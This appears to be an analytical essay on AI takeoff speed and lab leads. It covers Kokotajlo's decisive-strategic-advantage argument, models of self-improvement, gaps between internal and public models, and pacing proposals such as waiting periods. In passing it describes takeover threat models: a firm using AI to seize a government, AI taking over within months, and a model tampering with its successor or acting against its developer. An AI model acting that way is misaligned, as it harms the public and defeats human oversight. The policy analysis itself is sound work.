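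Kokotajlo bases his argument on military history. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead used to be. This estimate is loose, since he says he is not a historian, and defeating outdated fleets is much easier than ruling all the countries that owned them.

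In his model, a project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because each project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public innovations, the leader has 100 secret ones, and each of nine rivals has 50. The rivals have 450 secret innovations between them, but each can use only 1,050 innovations, while the leader can use 1,100. If projects with more innovations also make new ones faster, the leader's advantage grows even though other projects do most of the research.

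### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a field produces 100 ideas a year, a project with 300 secret ideas is about three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the project less than four months ahead, and it would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

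He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. But most of a leader's new ideas may come from public research. If 90 percent do, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows slightly, while the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

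A lead measured in time therefore shrinks as the whole field speeds up, unless the leader produces much of the progress itself. Kokotajlo concluded that a project responsible for only a small part of the research would find keeping a three-year lead through such a period almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

He still holds that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. He also thinks a company that did 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. His mistake therefore matters less in a concentrated field, where one lab may produce much of the acceleration itself.

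A reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that a model based on ideas would probably be better. If so, his correction weakens the original argument less than it appears to, because a developer's lead in ideas can keep growing while its lead in time shrinks.

### Leaks, revenue and coalitions

Spies, hackers and departing employees could pass on a leader's secrets. Kokotajlo replied that leaks would not become 10 to 100 times as frequent just because research became that much faster, since companies would still consist of people working in ordinary institutions. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets are harder to keep within a whole economy than within one company. The American lead in atomic bombs survived Soviet spying for four years, though a finished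 AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb.

A secretive project also gives up revenue. Competitors that sell their inventions can reinvest the income, and may end up with more chips and more ideas. Kokotajlo answered that investors and parent companies can support a project for years, as Google's parent company did when DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year. This would be harder in a booming economy, where a backer rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be too poor to do so three years later. But a company can avoid much of the problem by selling the use of a model while hiding how it works, as most AI labs now do.

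Other projects might join forces against the leader or refuse to trade with it. Trade already works a little like such a coalition, because a project that sells nothing has less money to buy what others have made. Kokotajlo thought an explicit coalition would be hard to organise, since AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. A large coalition would also struggle to keep its discoveries from the leader. The argument about talent is weaker if progress depends mostly on chips, because companies can pool chips more easily than talent.

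Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo thought a company might use advanced technology to gain control of the American government from inside, through lobbying and activism, rather than by fighting it.

### How a fixed lag becomes a growing gap

Suppose two labs follow the same path half a year apart, and we measure capability by how much research a lab's AI can do in a day. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI can always do 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much research as the follower's.

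Now suppose capability grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is a date at which the formula becomes infinite. No real system could reach T, but the curve may be a reasonable description for some time before then. If the follower is d years behind, the ratio between the two labs is

1 + d/(T − t).

| Time left until T | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
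| 2 years | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 years (about 5 weeks) | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |

Neither curve jumps, and the follower reaches each level exactly half a year after the leader. Even so, the leader goes from doing a quarter more research than the follower to doing six times as much, a change that a chart of the time lag between them would not show.

A ratio of 6 is not necessarily decisive. It would matter more in a cyberattack, which could be over in hours, than in a project that requires new factories. The follower might also have more chips, allies or soldiers. The leader has only half a year to turn its advantage into power over the rest of the world before the follower's AI catches up.

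### Whether research gets harder too quickly

The second curve assumes that better AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and AI software that is twice as good does twice as much research. Let r be the number of times the software doubles in quality whenever total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes

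2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows. If it is above 1, growth accelerates.

Forethought, a research group, estimated in 2025 that r would be about 1.2 when AI took over AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last. At 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long as the last, so progress would soon slow sharply. After also considering how close software might be to its physical limits, Forethought gave a 60 percent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

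The 1/(T − t) curve is much steeper than Forethought's central estimate because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which would require research not to get harder at all. If progress starts at one doubling a year, T would be about 1.4 years away on that curve but 8.7 years away if r is 1.2. In the slower case, a half-year lag would give a ratio of 1.4 at the start, 2.2 after five years and 30 after eight. The gap would still become huge, but rivals and governments would have several years to respond.

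Scarce computing power could prevent even this, because AI researchers may think of far more experiments than they have chips to run. In Greenblatt's formula, researchers' output has an exponent of 0.55, so progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Forethought's range for r extends well above 1.8, but its central estimate is below it.

Past data do not settle how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two models to figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. One implied that labs could replace computing power with more research labour. The other accounted for experiments needing more computing power as leading AI models grow, and implied that labs needed both.

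AI can also relieve the shortage by making chips do more. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model wrote programs for parts of some AI models, and that these ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on OpenAI's own chip as experts' versions. But even a 1.8-fold speedup is less than one doubling, and nobody can keep repeating it on the same program. Anthropic's own forecast of AI that designs its successors is conditional on having enough computing power.

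METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled shows that AI can speed up research, but not that each speed-up will lead to another. Anthropic's computing power was also growing over the same period, and people still directed the work. Better evidence of a self-reinforcing speed-up would be a pace that kept rising for several generations of models while computing power grew no faster than before.

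Experts who follow these figures closely still disagree. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that self-accelerating progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent.

### A threshold or a gradual approach

Yudkowsky expects a threshold like the one in a nuclear chain reaction, at k = 1, where k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI leads it to make. While k is below 1, progress depends on a steady supply of human ideas. Once k passes 1, the AI can keep improving without them, and a lab that reaches that point a week before its rivals might become unstoppable in that week.

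Christiano replied in 2018 that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at doing so. By the chain-reaction formula, each human improvement leads to 2 improvements in total when k is 0.5, and to 10 when k is 0.9. A lump of uranium with either value of k would be useless as a bomb, but an AI with either value would be extremely valuable to a lab. Companies are therefore likely to invest heavily in self-improvement well before the threshold, and outsiders are likely to see progress speeding up.

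Events in 2026 fit this part of Christiano's view fairly well. AI appears to have sped up research at Anthropic while still needing people to direct it. But gradual progress can still be fast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

A period of mediocre self-improvement protects rivals only if it lasts longer than the lag between labs. If the leader takes four months to go from mediocre self-improvement to great, a rival six months behind will not even have reached the mediocre stage by then. If the transition takes three years, the same rival will have two and a half years to use its own mediocre system before the leader has a great one. Christiano could therefore be right that every stage comes in order even if Yudkowsky is also right that only one lab reaches the last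 one.

### What internal models can do

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described internal debates in which some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use and others want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

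Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, used METR's chart to roughly measure the gap between Anthropic's best internal and public models on each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points on the AECI, or two months of progress at the company's recent pace, compared with 7 points in early December. The gap shrinks whenever Anthropic releases a model and grows again when staff get the next one, so its size depends on the dates. Brinton also counted a model only after most employees could use it, so a small team may have had it earlier.

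Mathematical results also give outsiders evidence of what unreleased models can do, since anyone can check a proof without access to the model that found it. On 8 September 2026, days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A model significantly more capable than Astra had produced it, so rivals who had just gained access to Astra were already a generation behind. In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

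Like the VP ≠ VNP proofs, these results provide little evidence about the size of a lab's lead. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on Navier–Stokes, so computing power may explain some of the achievement. OpenAI could distinguish this from the model's ability by giving Astra the same problem and the same number of agents. Mathematics is also unusually easy for a computer to check, and a model that excels at it may have a smaller lead in deciding which AI experiments to run.

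Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming product Codex, gave more direct evidence of the value of early access. He said Astra was probably his team's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and that it had let them bring some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's opinion about software products, which are easier to bring forward than better models. But by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were also using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of their own.

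### Why the internal gap might grow

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to widen for two reasons. First, as progress speeds up, the same delay before release means a larger difference in capability. Second, he expects the delay itself to grow, because a public release requires safeguards against misuse, legal work, agreements with cloud companies and extra training on tasks such as making slides, none of which helps a lab build its next model. Releases might also become unpopular if each one put more people out of work, while private research would attract less attention.

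Dwarkesh thinks the rewards of release are falling too, because a lab could expect to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. His figures, quoted in AdamYedidia's *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), come from an investment firm's leaked letter. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. The firm estimates that training, experiments and this internal use take more than 70 percent of Anthropic's computing power.

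These figures support Patel's claim about the direction of change, but they are weaker evidence that labs will soon stop serving customers. Customers still account for two thirds of Claude's use and help pay for the chips. A lab that held back its best model for a year would risk losing them to a competitor that released one nearly as good. The gap is therefore more likely to grow by a few months than without limit, at least until a lab can raise enough money without selling its best models.

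### Whether a lead compounds or spreads

Liberty asks whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads. Suppose a better internal model lets a lab add a fraction g to its lead in each generation, while rivals then copy a fraction s of what it has. After each generation the lead is

(1 + g)(1 − s)

times its former size. If g is 20 percent and s is 30 percent, the lead shrinks by 16 percent per generation. If s is only 10 percent, it grows by 8 percent and doubles in about nine generations. At this value of g, rivals have to copy at least a sixth of the lead each time to stop it from growing.

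Whether they can do so depends partly on whether the leader releases its models.

| How rivals catch up | After a public release | While the model stays internal |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Possible | Blocked unless outputs leak |
| Buying access for their own research | Possible | Blocked |
| Reading published methods | If the developer publishes | If the developer publishes |
| Hiring the leader's staff | Possible | Possible |
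| Theft of models or methods | Possible | Possible |

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is much cheaper than rediscovering the leader's methods, but the student model needs many answers and may not learn how to go beyond its teacher. Companies can also use a rival's model in their own work. Meta, for example, reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude and could fall behind quickly if Anthropic kept its best models to itself.

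Publication has often ended leads quickly, as it did with AlphaFold 2, but a lab that wants to protect its lead can publish less. It has less control over its staff, and a researcher who changes jobs remembers which experiments failed, which is often what a rival most needs to know. But Kokotajlo notes that the leading project attracts talent more easily, so hiring can lengthen a lead as well as shorten it.

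Theft can spread a lead even when there is no finished model to take. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that poor security could let others steal a company's new training methods. But using a stolen method may take months of work and many chips, and in a fast-moving field the method could be out of date by the time a rival masters it. Secrecy therefore slows the spread of a lead considerably but doesn't stop it.

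### A waiting period before a model builds its successor

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* legal limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

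Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the 14 days could grow over time.

The table shows estimates from two analyses of how much these waits would delay later AI systems. The middle columns come from Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), and the last column comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). ASI means artificial superintelligence.

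| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's analysis) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The waits add up over several generations of models, so the total delay can be longer than one wait. But it stays fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, far more than either analysis predicts.

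Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude separated the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland is more positive about the experiment because it gives a company practice, but he wants a longer wait.

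The effect on the gap between labs depends on who has to wait. If only the leader does, it loses up to 14 days of its lead with each generation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts a lab at a competitive disadvantage. If every lab waits, the follower stays just as far behind in time, but the lag produces a smaller gap in capability because feedback is slower. A law that applied only in the United States would also let Chinese developers catch up. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an international agreement.

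A waiting period also needs a clear starting date, since a model changes continually during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version and use that version only for safety testing until the wait is over. Training could continue during the wait. If the rule stopped training too, researchers would keep finding better methods without applying them, and the next model might make an unusually large jump.

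Regulators could instead limit the share of computing power that a company devotes to improving capabilities. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate such a cap as similar to a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period does more in the long run, as research comes to depend on the newest models.

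### Public release before internal use

Patel would add a condition to Amodei's proposal that a company could use a model to build its successor only after the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. This would limit the advantage a lab could get from private models and show governments and rivals what the lab could do. Brinton similarly suggests that labs use only public models for internal research.

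Many employees think their companies' best models are too dangerous to release, because users might trick them into helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Patel replies that a company that cannot control a model in public should not trust it to build an even more capable one. This argument is persuasive about the danger of a model acting against its developer, but less so about misuse. A lab can choose which employees use a model internally, but it cannot choose users as carefully after a public release.

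AdamYedidia likes the proposal but doubts that an uneventful public release would show that a model was safe for self-improvement. Ordinary users ask models for different things than researchers do, and few of them could give a model thousands of chips and the chance to tamper with its successor.

A release would also help foreign rivals. To prevent this, Patel suggests that public versions might refuse to do advanced AI research. But that would preserve much of the gap he wants to close, because after 90 days only the developer would be able to use the model for that research. Competitors could still learn from the model's other abilities, and the public would know roughly how capable it was.

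### Reporting on internal models

Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block internal use of a model as well as its release. These measures would let outsiders learn about a lead that no public benchmark shows, if the evaluators could report how capable the internal models were and when staff began using them.

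Westover doubts that anyone can rely heavily on risk assessments, because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Companies under pressure to continue might then get official approval for reckless plans. Lifland supports the reporting rules. He accepts that government decisions to block models will involve contested judgements, but would rather have the government make them than leave each company to judge its own risks.

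Measuring a lead is easier than proving that a model is safe, but publishing the measurement could help rivals. They would learn from a high score that a large improvement is possible, and might find clues in a detailed report about how the lab achieved it. Regulators could reduce this problem by receiving the scores immediately and publishing them a few months later. They would also need to test the models themselves, because a company would have a reason to report a low score if it expected a high one to delay its research.
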